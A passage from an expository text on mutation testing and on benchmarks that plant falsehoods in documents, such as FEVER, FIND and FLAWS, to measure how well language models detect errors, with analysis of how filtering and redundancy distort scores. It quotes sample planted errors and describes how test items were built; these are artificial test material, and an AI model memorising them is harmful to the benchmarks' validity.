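If a bug makes four tests fail and a mutant makes nine fail, including the same four, the overlap is 4/√(4 × 9), or 67%. The next table shows the results for the two rule-based tools and the three GPT-4o prompts.

| Method | Bugs detected | Coupling rate | Mutants that fail exactly the same tests as the bug | Average overlap | Mutation score |
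|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitest | 40.1% | 23.5% | 10.1% | 23.0% | 54.1% |
| Major | 66.9% | 38.9% | 9.6% | 35.5% | 52.1% |
| BugFarm | 58.6% | 47.9% | 8.4% | 17.7% | 76.2% |
| LLMorpheus | 68.5% | 51.7% | 9.3% | 24.1% | 75.4% |
| LLMut | 89.9% | 50.6% | 6.8% | 56.2% | 73.7% |

LLMut detected far more bugs than either rule-based tool, and it still detected more when Wang and colleagues drew an equal number of mutants from every method. In that comparison, LLMut detected 87.4% of the bugs and Major, one of the rule-based tools, detected 68.8%. The prompt made a large difference. BugFarm used the same model as LLMut with a different prompt and detected fewer bugs than Major.

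The coupling rates overstate how closely LLMut's mutants resemble real bugs. A smaller share of LLMut's mutants than of Major's failed exactly the same tests as the real bug. LLMut's coupling rate is higher because more of its mutants failed some of those tests along with unrelated ones. A mutant that crashes the whole program would fail every test, so it would count as coupled to any bug in that program while closely resembling few of them. LLMut's mutants were also easier to kill, as the mutation scores show. Unrelated failures cannot explain all of LLMut's advantage, because they reduce the overlap between the tests a mutant fails and those the bug fails, and LLMut had the highest average overlap.

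To check for memorisation, Wang and colleagues also counted exact matches, in which a mutant reproduced a real bug word for word. The 605 bugs from Defects4J are old enough to have been in the models' training data. The other 246, from a collection called ConDefects, date from March to June 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ends. LEAM, which appears in the next table, is a tool trained on real bugs and their fixes.

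| Method | Exact matches in Defects4J | Bugs detected, out of 605 | Exact matches in ConDefects | Bugs detected, out of 246 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 22 | 431 | 92 | 138 |
| LEAM | 287 | 424 | 56 | 120 |
| μBERT | 12 | 399 | 5 | 116 |
| LLMut with GPT-4o | 63 | 557 | 25 | 208 |

Closer resemblance to real faults did not mean stronger coupling with them. In Defects4J, LEAM produced 13 times as many exact matches as Major but detected slightly fewer bugs. In ConDefects, Major produced by far the most exact matches, but GPT-4o detected many more bugs with about a quarter as many matches. Given that result, memorisation is also unlikely to explain GPT-4o's success.

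Showing GPT-4o examples of real bugs did not help much either. LLMut normally includes six in the prompt, but on a subset of the bugs, GPT-4o detected 85.0% with the examples and 84.7% without. In a small trial, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for mutants with several changes each. The coupling rate rose from 38% to 51%, but the share of bugs detected stayed at 93%.

The models also produced more useless mutants than the rule-based tools. Almost a quarter of the mutants that GPT-4o wrote for LLMut did not compile, so no tests could run on them, compared with 3% of Major's. Another 8% of GPT-4o's mutants were duplicates, while Major produced none.

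More recent work selects training examples by behaviour. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026), researchers trained language models on 13,760 mutants, each of which had failed at least one bug-revealing test. A mutant could qualify even if its code looked nothing like the bug that the test revealed.

### Which uses does the evidence support?

The evidence best supports using mutants to find gaps in a test suite. An engineer can judge whether each surviving mutant matters. At Google, Petrović and colleagues found that programmers changed more tests in files where they had seen mutants more often, and that fewer of the later mutants in those files survived. Google did not assign projects to mutation testing at random, so other differences between projects may have contributed, although the researchers ruled out several. A planted falsehood that a model misses is useful in the same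 way, as a concrete example of something the model overlooks.

Mutation scores can also help compare test suites, but only if the suites have similar size and coverage and the difference in scores is large. Just and colleagues endorse this use, but warn against using mutants to decide which tests to delete. An engineer who removes every test that kills no additional mutant may remove the only test that would catch an incorrect algorithm.

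Mutants that work for one purpose may not work for another. Researchers have often used them to compare methods for locating a fault once a test has failed. A later experiment compared seven such methods on 310 real bugs. It reversed 40% of the earlier rankings from artificial faults, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant.

Little evidence supports reading a mutation score as the percentage of real bugs that a suite would find. Andrews and colleagues found the two figures about equal, but only for one program, and Namin and Kakarla could not confirm a close relationship for that program. Just and colleagues deliberately avoided interpreting absolute scores. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the programs' tests killed 52% of Major's mutants and 74% of those GPT-4o wrote for LLMut. The mutation score thus depended heavily on which tool made the mutants, much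 as the scores in Litvak's test depended on the choice of planted errors.

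## How falsehoods are planted in documents

If a mutation score depends on which tool made the mutants, a detection rate should depend on how testers planted the falsehoods. Some testers apply fixed rules, such as negating a sentence. Others pay experts to edit documents by hand, or have a language model write an error to suit each paper. An editor with more freedom can imitate more of the mistakes that authors make, but testers can be less sure that every edit introduces a falsehood.

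### Fixed rules for sentences

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example, in which 50 annotators produced 185,445 claims from Wikipedia for testing fact-checking software. An annotator received a sentence from the introduction of a popular article and wrote short claims based on it, each stating a single fact, then altered these claims using six types of mutation, taking up to a minute for each. The next table applies the six types to an invented claim about Halden Tools, "The southern branch brought in 30 million euros in 2025".

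| Mutation | Altered claim | Verdict according to the Halden report |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The southern branch's revenue in 2025 was 30 million euros | Supported |
| Negation | The southern branch brought in less than 30 million euros in 2025 | Refuted |
| Substitute something similar | The northern branch brought in 30 million euros in 2025 | Refuted |
| Substitute something dissimilar | The company's website brought in 30 million euros in 2025 | Not enough information |
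| Make more general | The southern branch had some revenue in 2025 | Supported |
| Make more specific | The southern branch brought in 30 million euros from exports in 2025 | Not enough information |

Only two of the six types of mutation produce a planted falsehood, so the type alone is not enough to tell whether a claim is false. Annotators therefore judged every claim in a separate step. They knew which article the claim came from but not which sentence, and had two to three minutes to find evidence and choose one of the three verdicts. They were told to be cautious. For example, a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can have two nationalities. About a fifth of the claims in the training set were labelled refuted.

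Even with rules, people tend to make the same edits. In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim without adding "not", so Thorne and colleagues redesigned the software to highlight that word and discourage its use. For a later dataset, *HoVer* (2020) used BERT, an early language model, to select some of the replacement words, because people kept drawing on a small, fixed vocabulary.

The claims in FEVER are standalone sentences, so a system has to search Wikipedia for anything that contradicts them. Thorne and colleagues' best system judged 51% of the claims correctly, but only 32% when it also had to supply the right evidence. A current model could probably judge many of these claims from memory.

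### Fixed rules for programs

To test whether a model notices that a program no longer matches its description, Li and Shin used four common mutation operators:

- replace an arithmetic sign, so that a + b becomes a − b
- replace a comparison, so that a < b becomes a ≥ b
- change a value, so that 10 becomes 9
- delete a line.

These rules produced 38,018 mutants from a standard set of programming tasks in six languages. Mutants are easy to make, but showing each one to a model takes time and money, so Li and Shin drew 100 at random for every combination of operator and language, or 2,400 in total. The model had to answer "1" if the program matched its description completely and "2" otherwise.

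GPT-4 detected about 85% of the mutants. It did best on arithmetic signs, at 90.3%, and worst on comparisons, at 81.5%. GPT-3.5 detected only about a third, ranging from 20.7% for changed values to 51.3% for deleted lines.

Li and Shin then added one worked example to GPT-3.5's instructions, and its average score rose from 33% to 85%, as large a gain as switching to GPT-4. But the example showed a faulty program whose correct answer was "2", the same as for every mutant. Some of the improvement may have come from GPT-3.5 becoming more likely to answer "2", rather than from reading the programs better.

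Li and Shin acknowledge that some mutants may be equivalent and that choosing operators carefully makes this less likely. But they chose their four operators because researchers use them widely and all four work in all six languages. Any equivalent mutants in the sample may have lowered the scores.

In *MuCoCo*, Chua, Lwin and Soremekun (2026) used similar rules to make equivalent mutants deliberately, as sham edits for programs. Their 11 operators make changes such as renaming a variable or writing 5 as 4 + 1. They ran each program's tests to confirm that it still behaved the same way, then gave seven models coding tasks based on the original and edited programs. In 14.8% of about 148,000 pairs, the edit changed whether the model's answer was correct or how it failed. For GPT-5 the figure was 2.9%.

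*Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) applies mutations to the task description instead of the program. One operator replaces precise words with vaguer ones, such as "sort" with "arrange", and another removes a constraint. The mutated description is not necessarily false, but a programmer who follows it may write the wrong program.

Rules and language models can also be combined. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), researchers first generated up to five mutants per task with fixed rules, and used a language model only where the rules were not enough. The model could introduce errors in a program's algorithm, the kind of bug for which Just and colleagues often could not think of a suitable operator.

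### Errors planted by experts

Lovering and colleagues gave financial experts much more freedom in building their collection, FIND. They first interviewed experts about the inconsistencies that matter in practice and listed the types. A team of financial experts then studied the guidelines, practised on spare documents and edited 500 real ones, 375 for testing models and 125 for development.

For each document, the expert received a suggestion about the type of inconsistency, whether it should involve text or tables, and how far apart the conflicting passages should be. The expert made the edit, marked the conflicting passages and explained the conflict in a sentence or two. The researchers reviewed each item as the experts worked, and again once the collection was complete. At two hours per item, the collection took about 1,000 hours.

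The suggestions were not binding, because good inconsistencies are hard to create. The team therefore labelled the types again afterwards. The next table shows how many inconsistencies of each type the test documents contain and how many GPT-5 found.

| Type | Number | Example | Found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 204 | A school district reports a total of 5,155 pupils, but the rows of the table add up to 5,208 | 68% |
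| Non-numeric | 63 | A company classes revenue it will not recognise for more than a year as a short-term liability | 70% |
| Structural | 108 | A passage about part-time work refers to a table that is actually about disability and occupation | 54% |

The experts planted only conflicts that a reader can find within the document. In one report, the text gives $32,813,163 and the table gives $38,813,163 for the same thing. A reader can tell that at least one is wrong, but would need outside records to find out which. A model can therefore succeed on FIND without knowing which statement is false.

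The conflict typically involves about five passages, which lie on average 30% of the way through the document. Lovering and colleagues regard this bias towards the beginning as a limitation. To score a model, they had GPT-4.1 compare the quoted passages and explanation for each inconsistency the model listed with those for the planted one. Its judgements agreed almost perfectly with human judgements on 200 responses.

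GPT-5 found 64% of the planted inconsistencies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 61%. Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026) adds results for newer models, including 76% for GPT-5.5. The next table compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5 on each source. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and 35,000 tokens fill about 60 pages.

| Source | Average length in tokens | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
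|---|---|---|---|
| US labour statistics reports | 10,000 | 87% | 92% |
| Credit analyses of planned bond sales | 12,000 | 67% | 83% |
| Quarterly company filings | 63,000 | 73% | 84% |
| Local government bond disclosures | 123,000 | 43% | 60% |
| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 52% | 63% |
| All sources | 63,000 | 64% | 76% |

Length explains part of the difference between sources. Lovering and colleagues found that the detection rate for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by about 2.6 percentage points for every additional 10,000 tokens, after controlling for the source and the type of inconsistency. In 78 of the 375 documents, no model in their original experiment found the planted inconsistency. These documents had a median length of 76,000 tokens, compared with 27,000 for the others, and 45% of their inconsistencies were structural, compared with 25% in the others. A model's score on FIND therefore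 depends on how well it keeps track of a long document as well as how well it recognises a contradiction.

### Deleting information

Experts can also delete something that readers need. Litvak, working with Claude, based the 100 errors in psychology papers on a list of 62 categories, and made the test harder by deleting text as well as altering it. One deletion removed a statistical transformation that the analysis required, and another removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

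Deletions that leave only true sentences behind are not strictly planted falsehoods, and they are also harder to find. Together, the systems that Litvak tested found 93 of the 100 errors, and all seven they missed were deletions. One of the seven removed a paper's statement that it reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without this statement, a careful reviewer would ask whether the researchers had left out unfavourable results.

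*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) compares the two kinds of edit in a test with 22 rewritten passages and 11 omissions. A system based on GPT-4o detected 86 to 91% of the rewrites but only 45% of the omissions. Claude Opus 4.8 detected every rewrite, but in 18 of 22 comparisons it also rated the undamaged version as medium or high risk.

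In Li and Shin's experiment, deleted lines were the easiest type of mutation for GPT-3.5, probably because the model also had a description of what the program should do and could therefore tell that something was missing. Psychology papers don't come with such a description.

### Errors written by language models

A language model can write errors much faster than an expert and can adapt each one to a particular paper's argument. Xi and colleagues began with 623 papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. They ran the procedure twice, once using Gemini 2.5 Pro to insert the errors and once using GPT-5.

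The inserting model read the paper and listed its main falsifiable claims. For each claim, it wrote one error that undermined it. The instructions called for a conceptual mistake that real authors might make and that would take graduate-level knowledge to notice. The altered paper had to remain coherent, so the model could change several passages to introduce a single error. It returned the original wording, the new wording and an explanation of the error.

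One of the papers studies reviewers who secretly agree to review each other's work. Reviewers bid for the papers they want, and a formula combines the bids with a measure of how well each paper fits the reviewer's expertise. In the original formula, a bid doubles the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed it so that a bid adds 0.1. For a typical fit of 0.52, a bid originally raised the score from 0.26 to 0.52, but in the altered paper the score rises only to 0.36. The paper reports that colluding reviewers obtained up to 30% of the papers they wanted, which is hard to explain with such a small bonus.

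Most of the errors did not make it into the final collection, which is called FLAWS. Fresh copies of the inserting model carried out three of the checks:

1. **Validity.** The model rejected edits that openly stated there was an error or merely pointed out an existing weakness.
2. **Expected difficulty.** The model rejected errors that it thought a language model would find more than about 20% of the time.
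3. **Location.** A program searched the paper for the original wording. If the closest match was not at least 90% similar, the inserting model had probably misquoted the paper, and Xi and colleagues dropped the error.
4. **Actual difficulty.** The model received the altered paper, learned that someone had broken one of its claims, and searched for the error. Xi and colleagues dropped every error that it found.

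They then converted the altered papers to PDF, but some conversions failed because files were missing. If several altered versions of a paper remained, they chose one at random.

| Errors remaining after each step | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the errors | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Validity | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Expected difficulty | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Location | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| Actual difficulty | 1,560 | 632 |
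| Creating the PDF | 1,287 | 468 |
| Choosing one error per paper | 448 | 265 |

The two models wrote very different numbers of errors. GPT-5 rejected 81% of its valid errors as too easy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected only 16%. When the PDFs were ready, 32% of Gemini's errors remained, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. The surviving errors are therefore much harder than the average error either model wrote, which lowers the scores. People who inspected a sample judged most of the errors to be genuine.

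### How Xi and colleagues scored the models

The model under test receives the PDF and may quote up to ten passages that it considers seriously wrong, starting with the worst. It succeeds if any of them matches the answer list, which contains the altered passages and any others that the edit made incorrect. For the paper on colluding reviewers, Gemini added to the list five passages that report how successful the reviewers were.

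Xi and colleagues compared each quotation with the passages on the list, counting how many words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of word changes / number of words in the longer passage)

If a model quotes a 20-word passage with six words wrong, the similarity is 1 − 6/20, or 0.7. A quotation counts as a match if its similarity is above 0.5 or if the model that inserted the error judges the two passages to be the same. Grok 4 found the altered formula with its sixth quotation, which had a similarity of 0.62, although the judge had not recognised the match. Gemini 2.5 Pro quoted four passages from this paper and missed the error it had planted.

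Under this rule, a model succeeds if it quotes the right passage, even if its reason is wrong. On FIND, the judge also considers the explanation.

| Model under test | One guess | Three guesses | Ten guesses | Ten guesses, errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ten guesses, errors by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 44.0% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 39.3% | 28.3% |
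| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 25.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 25.0% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 23.4% | 13.6% |

GPT-5 found the most errors, but much of its lead comes from making more guesses. It quoted about 8.5 passages per paper on average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro usually stopped at four. GPT-5 leads Gemini by 19.3 percentage points when each model is allowed ten guesses, but by only 3.5 points when each is allowed three.

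There is little sign that either inserting model was especially good or bad at finding its own errors. GPT-5 did 13 percentage points worse on its own errors than on Gemini's, and Gemini did 10 points better on its own than on GPT-5's. But the other three models also did worse on GPT-5's errors, by 7 to 11 points, so most of the pattern comes from GPT-5's errors being harder for all five models. The final difficulty check could also have hidden a model's advantage on its own errors, because it removed the errors that the inserting model had already found once.

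Xi and colleagues repeated the procedure with 100 papers from other areas of computer science, which yielded 115 errors. GPT-5 found 46.3% of them with ten guesses, and no other model found more than 28%. All five models date from 2025. GPT-5.5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-5 on FIND, which suggests that newer models would also do better on FLAWS.

### Who judges the edit, and what a reader needs to find it

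The methods differ in more than cost, as the next table shows.

| Test | Who judges whether the edit is false | What changes | What a reader needs to find the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorne and colleagues | Annotators who do not know the source sentence | Part of a single claim | Wikipedia, or a good memory of it |
| Li and Shin | Nobody judges individual edits | One sign, value or line | The description of the program |
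| Lovering and colleagues | The expert and the reviewers | Whatever creates one inconsistency | Other passages in the document, sometimes with professional knowledge |
| Xi and colleagues | The inserting model, with people checking a sample | One or more passages | Knowledge of the subject, and often other passages |

The most local edits are the easiest to verify, but they leave the most contradictions in the document. In FLAWS, at least 30% of the errors involve changes to more than one section of the paper. The model that inserted them was instructed to keep the paper coherent, so some of them may resemble the false Halden report in which every figure agreed with the others.

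The same instructions required that a reader be able to identify the error from the text alone. This partly conflicts with the requirement that the altered paper be consistent, because only someone who knows the subject can tell that a fully consistent paper is wrong. In the paper on colluding reviewers, a reader could recall the original formula from earlier work, or work out that a bonus of 0.1 is too small to produce the reported results. FIND also requires some outside knowledge. A reader has to know the accounting rule to see that a company has put revenue in the wrong category.

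A model that fails on FLAWS may therefore lack knowledge of the subject, while one that fails on FIND may have lost track of a figure from 50 pages earlier. This could help explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro came second of 11 models on FIND, just behind GPT-5, but last of five on FLAWS. The number of guesses probably contributed too. Gemini listed about five inconsistencies per document on FIND, more than GPT-5, but about four passages per paper on FLAWS, fewer than half as many as GPT-5.

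## What can distort the detection rate

A detection rate is the number of falsehoods a model caught divided by the number the tester planted, and both numbers can be wrong. Some edits may not produce false statements. The document may contain errors the tester doesn't know about, or the test may repeat one falsehood many times in slightly different forms. The tester may also have discarded items that a particular model caught easily. Software engineers have encountered a version of each problem in mutation testing.

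### Edits that leave the text true

No test can kill an equivalent mutant, so if 5 of 100 mutants are equivalent and the tester counts them anyway, even a perfect test suite scores only 95%. No tool can recognise every equivalent mutant. *Dynamic Mutant Subsumption Analysis using LittleDarwin* (2018) traces this limit to the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can solve it.

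For any program P, we can write a program that runs P and then prints "0", and a mutant that runs P and then prints "1". If P finishes, the outputs differ and a test can distinguish them. If P runs forever, neither program reaches its final print statement, so the mutant is equivalent. A tool that recognised every equivalent mutant could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing showed is impossible to do for all programs.

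The proof shows that no tool can always be right, but people can settle most individual cases. In *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild*, Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) inspected 1,992 mutants from seven Java projects by hand. They estimated that 1.8 to 5.2% of each project's mutants were equivalent, with a median of 3.0%. The work took more than 160 hours, an average of five minutes per mutant, and one mutant took over an hour. They also had to define what counts as the same behaviour, and under their definition a mutant that gives the right answers ten times more slowly is still equivalent.

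Some companies avoid the problem by having engineers review tests instead of mutants. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system in which a language model checks mutants for equivalence and engineers review only the new tests. Each of those tests kills a mutant by construction, so that mutant can't be equivalent.

For documents, testers have to ask people whether an edit made the text false. For FLAWS, Xi and colleagues checked one error from each inserting model in each of 59 papers. They judged 53 of the 59 errors inserted by Gemini 2.5 Pro to be valid, and 57 of the 59 inserted by GPT-5. The invalid edits restated an assumption, reframed a simplification or drew attention to a limitation the paper already had. The automatic validity check meant to remove edits of that last kind had rejected only about half a percent of the errors.

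Harmless edits, such as "up a quarter" in the Halden report, can lower or raise the detection rate, depending on whether the model flags them. GPT-5 found 44.0% of the errors that Gemini planted. In the sample, 6 of 59 such edits were harmless. At that rate, GPT-5 found 49% of the real errors if it flagged none of the harmless edits, and 38% if it flagged all of them. For the errors that GPT-5 planted itself, where it scored 30.9%, the same calculation gives a range of 28 to 32%. Because the sample is small, the true share of harmless edits by Gemini could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 20%.

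### Errors that were already there

Even carefully maintained texts contain contradictions before a tester edits them. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) describe CLAIRE, a system that takes a fact from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. They ran it on 700 randomly chosen facts from the English edition. CLAIRE flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of these, or 3.3% of the 700. The 99% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 5.0%, and the true rate is probably higher than 3.3% because CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

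These contradictions end up in tests that use Wikipedia as the standard of truth. In FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset, Semnani and colleagues found that other passages in Wikipedia contradicted 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported. According to one claim, the first Duke of Châtellerault held the title in 1492, which agrees with a table in one article. Another article shows that he was born in 1492 and received the duchy in 1515. A model that found the second article and correctly rejected the claim would be marked wrong.

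Unknown errors distort precision, the share of a model's flags that are correct, more than any other measure. A tester who knows about only one error in a document may count every other flag as a false alarm. Lovering and colleagues gave 50 research papers to GPT-5, half of which contained an inconsistency that their authors had later corrected. Only 12 of GPT-5's 208 flags matched those known inconsistencies, but Lovering and colleagues judged 136 of the other 196 to be real.

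precision, counting only known errors = 12 / 208 = 6%

precision, counting all real errors = (12 + 136) / 208 = 71%

The effect is also large in FIND, where GPT-5 found 64% of the planted inconsistencies and raised about 2.6 other flags per document. Experts graded a sample of the other flags and upheld 52.5%, which implies that GPT-5 found about 1.4 natural inconsistencies per document, compared with 0.64 planted ones. Its precision is about 20% if only the planted inconsistencies count as correct, and about 62% if the natural ones also count.

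The higher figures depend on difficult judgements. Before they discussed their answers, the financial experts agreed on only 59% of the flags, and the two researchers who graded the papers agreed on 68%. The documents' authors did not confirm any of the findings. But even if the graders were wrong about a third of the 136 flags they judged legitimate, precision on the research papers would still be 49%, about eight times the naive figure.

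Errors already in a document can lower the detection rate too, if the test limits the number of guesses. Suppose a perfect detector reads papers that each contain four natural errors and one planted one, all equally serious. If it lists the five in random order, its detection rate will average 20% with one guess and 60% with three. Xi and colleagues used peer-reviewed papers partly to reduce this problem, and FIND doesn't limit how many inconsistencies a model can list.

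Other tests inflate the detection rate. If the tester asks only whether a document contains an error, a model that notices a natural error but misses the planted one will answer "yes" and receive credit.

Lovering and colleagues also tried the experiment on a draft of their own paper. They changed a sentence to give the best models' detection rate as about 55%, although a table in the draft showed 64% and 61%. Gemini 2.5 Pro found this inconsistency and three others that nobody had planted. GPT-5 missed the planted one but found three real ones, including a wrong count of the test documents. A tester who checked only for the planted error would have given GPT-5 no credit.

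### Duplicates and easy items

Mutation tools often produce several mutants that test the same thing. If *N* mutants are exact duplicates, killing them all is worth no more than killing one, but *Mutation Analysis* (2022) points out that the mutation score counts them *N* times. Near-duplicates are harder to recognise. Mutant A subsumes mutant B if every test that kills A also kills B, so B adds nothing once the tests have killed A.

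The next table lists five mutants of the delivery program, which should give free delivery to members with more than nine items.

| Who gets free delivery in the mutant | Tests that kill it |
|---|---|
| Members with at least nine items | A member with exactly nine items |
| Members with more than five items | A member with six to nine items |
| All members | A member with nine items or fewer |
| Members, and anyone with more than nine items | A member with nine items or fewer, or a non-member with more than nine |
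| Anyone with more than nine items | A non-member with more than nine items |

A test with a nine-item member kills the first four mutants, and a test with a twelve-item non-member kills the last. Any suite that kills the "at least nine" mutant and the "anyone with more than nine" mutant must also kill the other three. These two are the subsuming mutants, and *Cerebro* (2021) describes a stricter score that counts only subsuming mutants. A suite that tests only a seven-item member and a twelve-item member kills three of the five mutants but neither subsuming one, so its ordinary score is 60% and its strict score is zero.

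Real programs have the same problem on a larger scale. *Assessing and Improving the Mutation Testing Practice of PIT* (2016) cites earlier studies in which only 9 to 10% of Java mutants and 1% of C mutants contributed to the result. Kushigian and colleagues mention a simulation in which test suites that were only 20% complete could reach a mutation score of 80%. *Threats to the validity of mutation-based test assessment* (Papadakis, Henard and colleagues, 2016) confirmed in a large experiment that subsumed mutants inflate the score.

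Redundancy can also change which method looks best. *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017) reports that several techniques for saving time by running fewer mutants performed well when researchers counted every mutant, but poorly when they removed the redundant ones. Researchers can't identify the subsuming mutants with certainty, because they would need to know how each mutant behaves on every possible input. Instead, they approximate the set by running all their tests on all the mutants.

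Even a small count can mislead. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) describes a change to the tests that let them kill eight more mutants, but all eight belonged to one group of related mutants. The number mainly reflected how many replacements the tool could make in one place.

Rules for editing documents produce the same kind of redundancy. In the Halden Tools report, a program could replace the 2025 revenue of 50 million euros with 60, 70, 80 or 90 million. Each edit contradicts the figures for the two branches, so a model that adds up the branches will probably catch all four, and one that doesn't may miss all four. But catching one edit is a less reliable sign that the others will be caught than it is in software, because a model's answers vary between runs.

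Related falsehoods also make a score look more precise than it is. A detection rate of 75% on 1,000 unrelated falsehoods has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the falsehoods instead come in 100 groups of ten, and a model catches or misses each group as a whole, the margin is about 8 points. Xi and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only one altered version of each paper.

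Adding easy items can reverse a ranking even when every item is valid. Suppose a tester has 50 easy falsehoods and 50 hard ones. Model A finds 95% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, while model B finds 85% and 50%, so B leads overall by 67.5% to 62.5%. If the tester uses a program to generate another 150 easy falsehoods and each model's rate on easy items stays the same, A leads by 82% to 78%.

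| Test set | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 easy, 50 hard | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| 200 easy, 50 hard | 82% | 78% |

Model B scores higher on the original test and model A scores higher on the enlarged one, although neither model has changed. A overtakes B once there are more than twice as many easy items as hard ones. The right mix depends on the errors the model will encounter in use, and a tester who lets a program fill up the test set has not considered what that mix should be.

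The results on FIND come close to such a reversal. On the two sources with the shortest documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88% and 71%, slightly ahead of GPT-5 with 87% and 67%. On the other three sources, GPT-5 was ahead by 3 to 12 percentage points. Each source supplied 75 documents, so GPT-5 scored higher overall. If about three-quarters of the documents had come from the two short sources, the models would have tied. Gemini's lead on the short documents is small enough to be due to chance, but the results still show that GPT-5's overall lead depends partly on the choice of documents.

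### Keeping only what a model missed

Removing easy items is reasonable, because a falsehood that every model finds cannot distinguish between models. But the last difficulty check in FLAWS discarded every error that the inserting model found, so the remaining errors are all ones that this model missed.

Suppose model M plants 1,000 errors and finds 600 of them, and the tester keeps only the 400 that M missed. Models N and P would each find 600 of the original 1,000. N comes from the same developer as M and tends to detect the same errors, so M also found 500 of N's 600. P is unrelated to M, so M found only 360 of P's 600, the overlap expected by chance.

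| Model | Found among all 1,000 | Also found by M | Found among the remaining 400 | Score after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 600 | 600 | 0 | 0% |
| N | 600 | 500 | 100 | 25% |
| P | 600 | 360 | 240 | 60% |

All three models are equally good at finding M's errors, but after the filter, P looks more than twice as good as N, and M looks useless. The filter lowers the measured detection rate of models that resemble the one that did the filtering.

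M scores zero only if it misses the same errors every time, which real models do not. In FLAWS, GPT-5 later found 30.9% of the errors that it had missed during the filtering, and Gemini found 23.4%. The conditions had also changed, since during the filtering the models read each paper's source code instead of a PDF, and Xi and colleagues did not yet use a language model to recognise loosely worded matches. Some errors may therefore have survived the filtering because the model had found them but quoted them too loosely.

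Chance alone can lower scores considerably. Suppose M has a 90% chance of finding each of 500 errors and a 30% chance of finding each of another 500. On average it finds 600 in the first run, leaving 50 of the easier errors and 350 of the harder ones. If it searches these 400 again, it should find 45 of the easier ones and 105 of the harder ones, a total of 150. Its detection rate drops from 60% to 37.5%, although its ability hasn't changed.

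Filtering probably had a substantial effect in FLAWS. In the last difficulty check, Gemini found 47% of the remaining errors and GPT-5 found 53%. GPT-5's overall score of 39.1% is therefore a poor estimate of the share it would find among unfiltered errors planted by a language model.

To compare the models more fairly, Xi and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates how hard each model's inserted errors are to find from how well each model finds errors. They excluded results in which a model searched for errors it had inserted itself. The ranking was the same as with ten guesses, although the confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap.

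This correction removes M from the comparison but would leave N in it. N matters little for the original results, because DeepSeek, Grok and Claude come from different developers than the two inserting models. But if a newer GPT or Gemini model is tested on the same papers and has inherited some of its predecessor's blind spots, it will score lower than an equally good model from another company.

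A difficulty filter also keeps edits that are hard to find because they aren't errors. In a software example from Kushigian and colleagues, 5 of 100 mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 80, so equivalent mutants make up a quarter of the 20 survivors. The share can be higher in practice. *(Un-)Covering Equivalent Mutants* (2010) found that about 45% of the undetected mutants in a sample from seven Java programs were equivalent.

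Engineers particularly want stubborn mutants, which survive the existing tests although a better test could kill them. But Kushigian and colleagues cite evidence that some mutation operators that produce many stubborn mutants also produce many equivalent ones. Testers who ask a language model for subtle errors may face the same trade-off, because a very subtle edit may change nothing important. They should therefore have people check the labels after filtering, when the share of harmless edits is likely to be highest.

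### Graders whose marks should fall

When a model grades answers, a tester can plant increasing numbers of falsehoods and check whether the marks fall. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025), in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?"), did this with 100 questions that people had typed into Google and answers drawn from Wikipedia. A language model first paraphrased each answer to make version A0. Software then picked out the dates, names and other facts in the answer, excluding any that shared words with the question. The language model ranked these facts by importance, and the software divided the most important ones into four groups. Altering one group after another produced versions A1 to A4, each adding new falsehoods to the previous version.

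One question asks from whom the United States won its independence. A1 changes the date of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, and A2 changes the year to 1781. A3 removes Independence Day's status as a federal holiday, and A4 changes the country the colonies won independence from to Spain.

Gharsallah and colleagues tested two kinds of grader. A judge is a language model that reads an answer and marks it. A pipeline breaks the answer and a correct reference answer into claims, compares the two sets and calculates the mark from the number of claims that match. One pipeline, from a toolkit called RAGAS, uses GPT-4o-mini for every step. The other uses a language model to split the text and a smaller model, trained to recognise contradictions, to compare the claims.

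They measured how closely the marks followed the levels from 0 to 4. The Pearson correlation is −1 if the mark falls by the same amount at every level, and Kendall's is −1 if the marks put the versions in the right order, even if the drops differ in size.

| Grader | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Six models used as judges | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
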